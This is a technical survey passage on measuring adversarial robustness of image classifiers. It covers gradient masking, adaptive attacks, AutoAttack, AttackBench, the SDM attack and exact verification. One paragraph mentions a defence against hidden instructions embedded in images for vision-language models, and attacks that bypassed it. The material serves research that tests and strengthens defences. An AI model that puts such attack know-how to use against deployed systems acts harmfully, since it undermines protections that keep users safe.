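The Square Attack's failure on JEM-10 seems to have a cause other than noisy scores. Croce and Hein judged that randomness had little influence on this family of models, so they built the adversarial images on a sister model, JEM-0, without averaging, and reused them on JEM-10. The Square Attack had already left accuracy at 73.12% on JEM-0, where Auto-PGD reduced it to 7.19%, so most of the failure was present without JEM-10's extra randomness.

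Croce and Hein also compared each of AutoAttack's four attacks with the best of the four on each of their 49 models without randomness. The largest gap on any model was under 12 points for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for the Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can often detect masking without knowing the cause. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

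- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without gradient access beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling in the ball, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not produce many more successes.

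The thermometer encoding paper reported results that show the second symptom. The model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made using another model.

The third symptom is easiest to check at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can be at most 10%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that had reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. Its designers had cited the curve containing this result as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The attack probably failed because an extra logarithm in the loss made the gradients numerically unstable.

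The usual tests for a failing gradient attack can raise false alarms and can also miss real failures. Kurakin and colleagues saw FGSM outperform BIM at very large budgets on a network with no defence. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a failure that these tests do not detect, in which one of the two logits in the margin dominates the gradient and pulls the attack in a poor direction. This affected six of the 17 adversarially trained models in that study, and an attack that treats the two logits separately lowered their measured robustness by more than 2 points.

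A stricter check is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) uses a test that replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that misses some of these examples is too weak to evaluate the original model. The attack from the defence's first evaluation found them for only 60% of inputs.

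### Attacks adapted to the defence

Which layer to approximate and how many random draws to average depend on the defence, so a standard attack can't set them in advance. Athalye and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of those seven and to 55% for the other. The two defences that held up to their published claims both used adversarial training. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that retrieve documents, Tramèr and colleagues later tested thirteen more defences in the same way and got the same result.

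AutoAttack has not made this work unnecessary. The defence that Zhang and colleagues tested feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It takes predictions from several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which normalises the scores and then keeps the third-highest for each class. They built up their attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255:

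| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

After AutoAttack, replacing CrossMax caused the biggest drop on either dataset. None of these techniques was new. The defence had looked credible partly because unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do on many robust models. But a model's gradients can produce such features even if the model isn't robust.

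Adapted attacks can also contain implementation errors. The first version of this one ran in several stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow by 8/255 at each stage. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught this error.

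An attacker who knows the defence can still choose an attack that fails. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) protects models that read images and text by masking the parts of an image that seem to carry hidden instructions. The obvious adapted attack, which sends gradients through the masking step, was unstable and failed, but other adapted attacks raised the attack success rate. Testing only the obvious attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

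*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model clearly relied on gradient masking, but models that reconstruct realistic detail lost only a little accuracy under several attacks adapted to them. PGD with the true gradients was usually the best attack on these models or close to it, as one would expect without masking. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so some masking may remain at that limit.

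*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that alters the scores so that they consistently point the attacker in a wrong direction. It kept its performance against averaging and an attack that tries to learn its pattern. The averaging result is weak evidence, because averaging removes random noise and this distortion is not random.

### Does reinforcement learning stop gradient attacks?

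In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (June 2026) reported that changing only how a classifier learns had a large effect on its accuracy under attack. During training, their network guesses a class, picking at random half the time, and gets a reward if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with 250 steps and an $\ell_2$ budget of 7, an ordinary six-layer network was 5% accurate and one trained by reinforcement learning was 56% accurate.

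The result has two of the warning signs. First, quadrupling the budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the second network's accuracy only from 71% to 69%, while the ordinary network fell from 54% to 18%. Second, when Zou and colleagues computed the perturbations on the ordinary network and applied them to the second network, with the same norm and budget, accuracy fell to 8.29%. Adversarial inputs therefore existed that PGD had failed to find, as Zou and colleagues also conclude. They measured smaller gradients in the second network, and the gradients' direction changed erratically from one step to the next. The erratic direction probably matters more, since their $\ell_2$ attack divides each gradient by its length.

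The benefit almost disappeared under other attacks. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, PGD left the ordinary network with 13.35% accuracy and the other with 15.76%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 15.42% and 16.71%, and the Square Attack left 11.6% and 11.96%. The Square Attack figures may also reflect earlier attacks, because in every row of the results accuracy falls or stays level from one part of AutoAttack to the next, as it would if each attack ran only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

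Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training looks more promising. The combination had 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone, and 30.88% on the perturbations computed for the ordinary network. But Zou and colleagues did not test any attack designed specifically for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

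## Which attack finds the most on the same models?

Almost any gradient attack breaks an undefended image classifier, so comparing attacks requires models that resist them. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network that classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly. One FGSM step at $\epsilon = 0.3$ cut its accuracy to 6.4%, so a better attack could lower accuracy by at most another 6.4 points. They then trained networks on images perturbed by PGD and attacked these networks in several ways.

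### Steps, restarts and losses on one robust model

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the robust network gave these results:

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD with the CW loss | 30 | 46.8% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |

Seven-step PGD also generated the training images. Running PGD for 20 steps of the same size instead of seven lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points, so an evaluation that reuses the training attack overstates the model's robustness.

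PGD with the CW loss took 30 steps and still fooled the network on fewer images than PGD with cross-entropy did in 20. The loss seems to be the reason. Croce and Hein later ran PGD on a published version of this network, with 100 steps and five restarts for each loss. Their best version left accuracy at 44.81% with cross-entropy and 45.77% with the CW loss. But the CW loss did better on average over their 43 models, so one network is not enough to rank the two losses.

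The MNIST tests, at $\epsilon = 0.3$, also varied the number of runs:

| Attack | Steps | Runs | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD with the CW loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 steps to 100 takes 2.5 times as much computation and gains 1.4 points. That is half the gain from 20 runs, for far less computation. At least on this model, an evaluator with limited computation would do better to lengthen the run before adding more runs.

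The order changes again when the attacker computes the perturbations on a different network. Using an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, seven-step PGD left 64.2% of images correctly classified, FGSM 67.0% and PGD with the CW loss 78.7%. The CW loss was within a point of the best attack when it had the right gradients, but it was 14.5 points behind here. Tests of transfer therefore can't rank attacks on the inner maximisation. (Perturbations from an undefended copy hardly worked at all, leaving about 86%.)

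### How AutoAttack is built

AutoAttack removes most of these choices because Croce and Hein fixed the settings of its four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and the Square Attack. The two targeted attacks run for 100 steps on each of nine target classes.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet. FAB uses targets because its untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted form compares only the target class with the true one.

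Auto-PGD is run with targets because they usually make it stronger. With the DLR loss, nine targeted runs fooled 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models on more images than five untargeted restarts did, by up to 12.5 percentage points. The targeted attack had an 80% larger budget, but that alone rarely gains so much. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts did better on six of nine models.

Attacks with similar totals can break different images, so taking the worst case for each image can find more errors than using the best single attack. On a 2019 model trained with bilateral adversarial training, FAB was the best single attack and left 29.10% of images correctly classified, while the four attacks together left 26.93%. Of the 10,000 test images, the model classified 217 correctly under FAB but misclassified them under at least one of the other attacks.

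### Why the order reverses between CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The next table gives the accuracy of published versions of the two robust networks under each attack. The last column gives the number of models, out of 49 tested in the same way, whose accuracy under that attack was lower than the defence's own paper reported.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | Below the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
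| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% | 21 of 49 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 90.57% | 45 of 49 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 93.69% | 39 of 49 |
| Square | 53.10% | 88.56% | 17 of 49 |
| All four | 44.04% | 88.50% | 48 of 49 |

The Square Attack trails every gradient attack by more than 8 points on CIFAR-10 but leads them by 2 points on MNIST, where the other three attacks together find only six images out of 10,000 that Square misses. Square was also the best of the four, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models.

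The results with restarts suggest why. With cross-entropy loss, giving Auto-PGD five restarts instead of one run lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on the CIFAR-10 network and by 1.17 on the MNIST network. A gradient attack on MNIST evidently depends more on where it starts, as expected if more of its runs end at poor local maxima. Square can jump out of these maxima, at least while its squares are large.

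The size of the ball probably contributes, because a budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255 and a gradient computed at one point has to stay useful over a much longer distance. FAB relies on a local linear estimate of the decision boundary, and it is the weakest attack on the MNIST network. MNIST images are also small, with 784 pixel values, so the Square Attack's 5,000 queries amount to more than six per value, compared with fewer than two on CIFAR-10.

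### Forty-nine published defences

Croce and Hein's wider test covered 49 deterministic models, which make no random choices when they classify, from recent defence papers. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points from the published figure for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. Only one model did not score below its published figure, with 52.84% under AutoAttack against 52.81% published. Its designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradients per image.

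The corrections also changed the ranking of the defences. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 68.7% but only 36.45% under AutoAttack, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older network.

Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable component, always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The Square Attack sometimes fell further behind than the 70-point maximum that Croce and Hein report. In their supplementary results, a CIFAR-10 model tested at a budget of 0.02 kept 88.55% accuracy against Square but only 0.01% against Auto-PGD with targeted DLR.

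The full ensemble is worth running because an evaluator usually can't tell in advance whether one attack will be enough. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, targeted DLR alone came within 0.3 points of all four attacks together. On the other six it fell between 0.65 and 4.3 points short, and the published figures for all six were at least 23 points too high. The other three attacks therefore contributed most on the models whose original evaluations were badly wrong.

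### AttackBench: 102 implementations with equal budgets

*AttackBench* is better suited than AutoAttack to showing which method uses computation best, because it limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack's components have different budgets. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. It excludes the Square Attack because that attack uses no gradients.

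The benchmark needs a single scale for fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, so it looks for the smallest successful perturbation in every case. For a fixed-budget attack it runs ten searches at different values of $\epsilon$, which have to share the 2,000 passes. It then plots the accuracy left against $\epsilon$ and measures the area under the curve. If $A$ is the area for the attack, $A^*$ the area for the best result of any attack on each image, $\rho$ the accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best results break every image, the score is

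$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

The score runs from 0, for an attack that never succeeds, to 1, or 100%. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, with best known distances of 2 and 4 levels, and an attack finds distances of 3 and 4. The areas equal the mean distances, which are 3 for the best known results and 3.5 for the attack. Since $\epsilon_0$ is 4, the score is $(4-3.5)/(4-3)$, or 50%.

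If we add a third image that every attack breaks at 20 levels, $\epsilon_0$ rises to 20, and the same attack scores 97% with the same error on the first image. One unusually hard image can therefore raise the scores of all attacks and bring them closer together. Scores are comparable between attacks on the same model, but much less so between models.

These are the average scores over the five CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$, with the best implementation of the stronger attacks and the worst of the two weakest:

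| Attack | Library | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Original | 97.6 |
| Auto-PGD | Original | 97.5 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2 |
| PDPGD | AdvLib | 90.8 |
| FGSM | Five libraries | 62.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | ART | 62.5 |

An attack's age is a poor predictor of its rank. BIM dates from 2016 but is only three points behind the leaders, and it beats PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack from 2021 that adapts its step size. The leaders do adjust their step sizes during the run, and *AttackBench* found that no attack with a fixed step size ranked first under any norm.

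FGSM and the full Carlini-Wagner attack scored almost the same, although FGSM used about 60 of the 2,000 passes allowed and Carlini-Wagner used nearly all of them. Carlini-Wagner's results vary widely. AdvLib's version scored 94.9 on one adversarially trained model and 0.6 on another, where it succeeded on every image but with perturbations far larger than necessary. The limit on passes may partly explain this, because it shortens the attack's search.

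### The library can matter more than the attack

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, five libraries' versions of PGD used about 1,000 steps each and scored between 77.4 and 96.9. Foolbox's BIM scored 98.4, only 1.5 points above AdvLib's PGD, so the larger gap between Foolbox's BIM and ART's PGD doesn't show that random starts do serious harm.

Sometimes the cause is a default setting. ART's Auto-PGD uses five restarts, while the original uses one. When the number of passes is fixed, the extra restarts use up the budget before the search over $\epsilon$ reaches small perturbations, even though more restarts normally make an attack stronger. Under $\ell_1$, the score falls from 90.9 to about 26. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, so they need two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

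Other gaps are harder to explain. On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0 and the original code scored 39.1. *AttackBench* points out that AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss and the original uses cross-entropy, but that difference is unlikely to account for 58 points. On the ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested under $\ell_\infty$, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 30.9% with cross-entropy and 32.0% with DLR, so cross-entropy was slightly more effective.

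The lower scores in the benchmark also need caution, because they may be too high for attacks that stop early or often fail. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image on the undefended network and never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified. By the definition above, its score should be close to 0, but the published score is 66, ten points above FGSM's. This problem should hardly affect the top attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

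### RobustBench up to 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, the newest from 2024. The leader is a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network, with a technique called MeanSparse. It correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The leader in late 2020 classified about 66% correctly under AutoAttack.

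Part of that rise comes from better accuracy on unaltered images, since a robustness figure can't exceed that accuracy. AutoAttack makes the leading model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right, compared with half for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The leading model is still 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Bunzel found.

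The 30 ImageNet models were tested at a budget of 4/255, smaller than CIFAR-10's. Their accuracy averages 73.12% without an attack and 46.69% under AutoAttack. The 46.69% is not directly comparable with CIFAR-10's 53.44%, partly because the budgets differ.

The leaderboard compares defences fairly in the sense that every model faces the same attack. But the attack has changed little since 2020, and designers can test a defence against it before submitting. A defence that resists this ensemble may still fail against an adapted attack, as the one using CrossMax did.

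### SDM against AutoAttack

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes an attack meant to address a known weakness of cross-entropy, which can lead a search past an adversarial input to a point with a higher loss. In their test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed with cross-entropy but succeeded with the CW loss on about 190 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On average, the failed attempts had higher cross-entropy than the successful ones.

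SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization) splits the search into stages. The first lowers the true class's probability $p_y$. Each later stage $n$ uses a ratio which, as long as the model is still right, is

$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)} + 10^{-10}},$$

where $p_\tau$ is the highest wrong-class probability and $p_{(n)}$ the $n$-th highest of all. In stage 2, $p_{(2)}$ is $p_\tau$ itself, so the denominator is constant and the attack simply climbs the difference between the two probabilities. From stage 3 on, the loss also rises when $p_\tau$ pulls away from a lower-ranked class. A run of 500 steps consists of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

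Liu and colleagues report success rates as a share of all test images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. Subtracting a success rate from 100% therefore gives the model's accuracy under that attack. The results here are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART |
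|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 steps | 43.45% | 51.53% |
| PGD with the CW loss, 500 steps | 43.72% | 46.30% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 runs of 50 steps | 42.72% | 50.63% |
| SDM, 500 steps | 41.21% | 45.57% |
| AutoAttack | 41.30% | 44.90% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD | 40.98% | 44.65% |

On MART, changing the loss in ordinary PGD gains most of SDM's 5-point lead over Auto-PGD. On the other model, PGD broke almost the same number of images with either loss, but 1.84% of the test set broke only with cross-entropy and another 1.57% only with the CW loss. Running both and counting an image as broken if either succeeds would leave 41.88% of the test set unbroken, within 0.7 points of SDM, using twice the steps.

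Across eight combinations of defence and dataset, SDM alone was on average 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack but used only 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made the ensemble 0.41 points stronger. SDM's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation, while using it in the ensemble improves the final robustness estimate only slightly.

Liu and colleagues chose how to divide SDM into cycles and stages by testing it on standard adversarial training and MART, with the same networks and datasets as in their later comparison. The choice could change the result by more than 3 points at ten steps, but by only a few hundredths of a point at 50, so this tuning probably doesn't explain the results at 500 steps.

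On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD broke more images than SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, although the paper describes SDM as the strongest attack. Every stage of SDM uses probabilities, so a saturated softmax should weaken its gradients much as it weakens those of cross-entropy. The main tests provide little evidence on this because they covered only adversarially trained models.

### Tests on a vision-language model

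CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names. Liu and colleagues attacked an undefended CLIP model on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps per attack. The model's accuracy was 51.24% without an attack. PGD reduced it to 2.45%, Auto-PGD to 1.68%, PGD with the CW loss to 1.43% and SDM to 0.75%.

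On this model the CW loss beats cross-entropy by one point, but it was 1.3 to 3.7 points worse on five adversarially trained models in the same test, including three vision transformers. The CLIP result mostly confirms that undefended models are poorly suited to ranking attacks, since even the weakest of the four attacks succeeded on nearly every input. That result also applies only to choosing between class names. When a vision-language model writes free text, there is no single true class, so an attacker needs a different loss.

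Liu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on one of the transformers, Swin-L. It reduced accuracy to 29.48%, compared with 29.69% for SDM, but took 112 hours on one GPU instead of about three.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The most common problem in comparing attacks is that they use different amounts of computation, and giving them equal step counts doesn't always solve it. A step may take one backward pass in one attack and two in another, and an attack that searches for a minimum distance has to divide its steps between several perturbation budgets. Counting passes, as *AttackBench* does, is fairer. But a limit on passes favours attacks designed for that scale, and a ranking at 2,000 passes may not hold at 200,000.

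If researchers tune their own attack but run the others on default settings, the result partly measures the tuning. *AttackBench* avoids this bias by running every attack on its defaults, but this penalises attacks whose library has poor defaults. Croce and Hein avoided much of this problem by comparing Auto-PGD with the best of six PGD versions on each model.

An attack's rank under one norm is also a poor guide to its rank under another. On the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AdvLib's PGD scored 95.9 under $\ell_\infty$ and 29.4 under $\ell_2$ in *AttackBench*. In the $\ell_2$ tests of Liu and colleagues, PGD with the CW loss broke 94.27% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 2.0 and only 94.74% at 3.0, while ordinary PGD broke 99.99% at 3.0. A working attack should break almost every image at the larger budget, so the CW version was probably misconfigured, and SDM's large lead over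 it under $\ell_2$ is weak evidence that SDM is the stronger attack.

Some implementations also return the last point of the run even if an earlier one was better, so a weak result may come from the choice of output rather than the search. *AttackBench* avoids this by recording every input that an attack submits and keeping the closest adversarial one.

Finally, small differences between two attacks are most informative when both ran on the same images and the same weights. At an accuracy near 50%, the random choice of test images alone gives a standard error of half a percentage point with 10,000 images and about 1.6 points with 1,000. Most of this error cancels when both attacks use the same images, but not when a researcher copies a rival attack's result from another paper, so a half-point lead over a copied result is weak evidence that the new attack is stronger.

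## How close do the attacks come to the true maximum?

Comparing attacks shows which one gets closest to the true maximum, but not how close it gets. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so it can have several peaks, and PGD may climb to one that isn't the highest. Even in the two-variable problem, PGD got stuck at a second local maximum from 32% of its starting points.

### Why the exact problem is hard

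Each unit in a ReLU network is either active and passes on its input, or inactive and outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the logits are linear in the input, and solving one linear program for each wrong class finds the largest margin. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but the attacker doesn't know which states lead to the best input, and $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For a network with 300 units, that is about $2\times10^{90}$.

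Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to check this clause:

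$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big).$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. Adding up the results for $k$ clauses gives a network whose output can reach $k$ only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all. A few more units ensure that every input is 0 or 1. Anyone who could always find the network's highest output could therefore solve every 3SAT problem.

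Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attack exists, that is, whether the ball around an input contains a point that a ReLU classifier labels differently. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that the inner maximisation, which means finding the highest loss in a box of inputs such as an $\ell_\infty$ ball, is also NP-hard.

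Even approximating the answer is hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest $\ell_1$ distance to an adversarial example for a network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

All these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi point out that they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. We therefore need experiments to find out how well attacks do on trained networks.

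### A hundred thousand random starts

To explore the inner maximisation, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran it until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, that distance is about 1.4 in $\ell_2$, compared with 3.5 between opposite corners of the ball. The perturbations were also nearly perpendicular to one another. Yet the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers.

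Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, will find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every first-order attack. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

Even 100,000 restarts of PGD can miss a maximum. They have at least a 95% chance of finding a particular maximum only if at least 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the share can be far smaller. For example, if PGD reached a maximum only when 100 particular colour values all started on the correct side of their original values, about one start in $10^{30}$ would succeed.

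The clustering is also in cross-entropy loss, and runs with almost the same loss can differ in whether they cause a misclassification. That may be why extra restarts lowered accuracy on the robust MNIST network even though the losses were so similar.

### Has the conjecture held up?

The conjecture has held up well on the two robust networks of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points more on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points more on MNIST than the strongest PGD tests in the original paper. The extra reduction on MNIST came almost entirely from the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so falls outside the conjecture.

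On other defences, PGD poorly predicted how well other first-order attacks would do. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed against the model of Pang and colleagues, but Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss succeeded on every image. This doesn't strictly refute the conjecture, because the second attack maximised a different loss and may not have found a higher cross-entropy. But anyone who relied on PGD with cross-entropy would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

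The conjecture is most credible for networks trained on PGD perturbations and tested under the same norm. Even for these networks, running an attack cannot prove that no worse input exists.

### Solving the problem exactly

Exact solvers can show how close an attack comes to the true maximum, at least on small networks. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It is an SMT solver, which combines logical case-splitting with a specialised solver, here one for arithmetic. Reluplex temporarily allows units' outputs to differ from $\max(x,0)$, then corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when the corrections are not enough. The search ends with either an adversarial input or a proof that the ball contains none.

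Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each uncertain unit a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $x$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$. The solver then searches over the switches.

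A unit needs no switch if its input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, as most units' inputs do when the ball is small. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLU units, but on average only about 1,900 needed a switch. The training method also greatly affects the time per image. Of two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one took 3.5 seconds on average and the other, which was trained on PGD perturbations, took 136.

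The table converts their error rates into accuracies. "Certified" marks networks trained to lower a proven upper bound on the worst loss, with a separate network for each budget. Some accuracies are ranges because the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Dataset and training | ReLU units | Budget | Accuracy after PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
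| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

PGD comes within about a percentage point of the true value in four of the seven rows, but it is almost 10 points off on MNIST at 0.4. These differences understate how often PGD failed, because most images either had no adversarial example in the ball or were misclassified before the attack. Among correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, PGD missed 43% at a budget of 0.4. On the PGD-trained network, it missed 12%.

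Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example lay only just inside the ball. In such cases, adversarial inputs tend to fill very little of the ball, so few starting points lead to them. In the two-variable problem, for example, the nearest adversarial input is 7.1 levels away, out of 8 allowed, and a single PGD run fails 45% of the time. The analysis of the misses used one random start per image, so restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples. The pattern also suggests that a network could be made to look robust when it isn't, by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the ball.

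### How much too long are the perturbations?

The error of a minimum-norm attack is how much farther its adversarial example is from the original input than the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured this error for the Carlini-Wagner attack by using Reluplex in a binary search for the true minimum distance. They tested an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, targeting all nine wrong classes for each of ten images.

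Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 $\ell_\infty$ problems. On these, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a PGD-trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 problems, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. The true minimum was on average just under 12% smaller than the attack's distance on both networks, but in many individual cases it was 30% or 40% smaller.

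In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the best solution and then settled in a poor local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent hardly helped. Starting with a small step towards the best solution did help, but an attacker would already need to know that solution.

Errors of this kind matter less when an attack is used to compare two models. On the 35 problems that Reluplex solved for both networks, PGD training raised the Carlini-Wagner distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the true distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Both slightly more than quadrupled, so the attack measured the benefit of the training almost correctly.

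Marro and Lombardi ran a larger comparison, using the mixed-integer solver on over 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The table shows how far each attack's $\ell_\infty$ distance exceeded the exact distance on average, and how often the excess was less than one intensity level.

| Attack | Excess, MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 | Within one level, MNIST | Within one level, CIFAR-10 |
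|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% | 28.2% | 69.2% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% | 53.6% | 80.3% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% | 51.8% | 77.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| Best of seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% | 79.8% | 98.4% |

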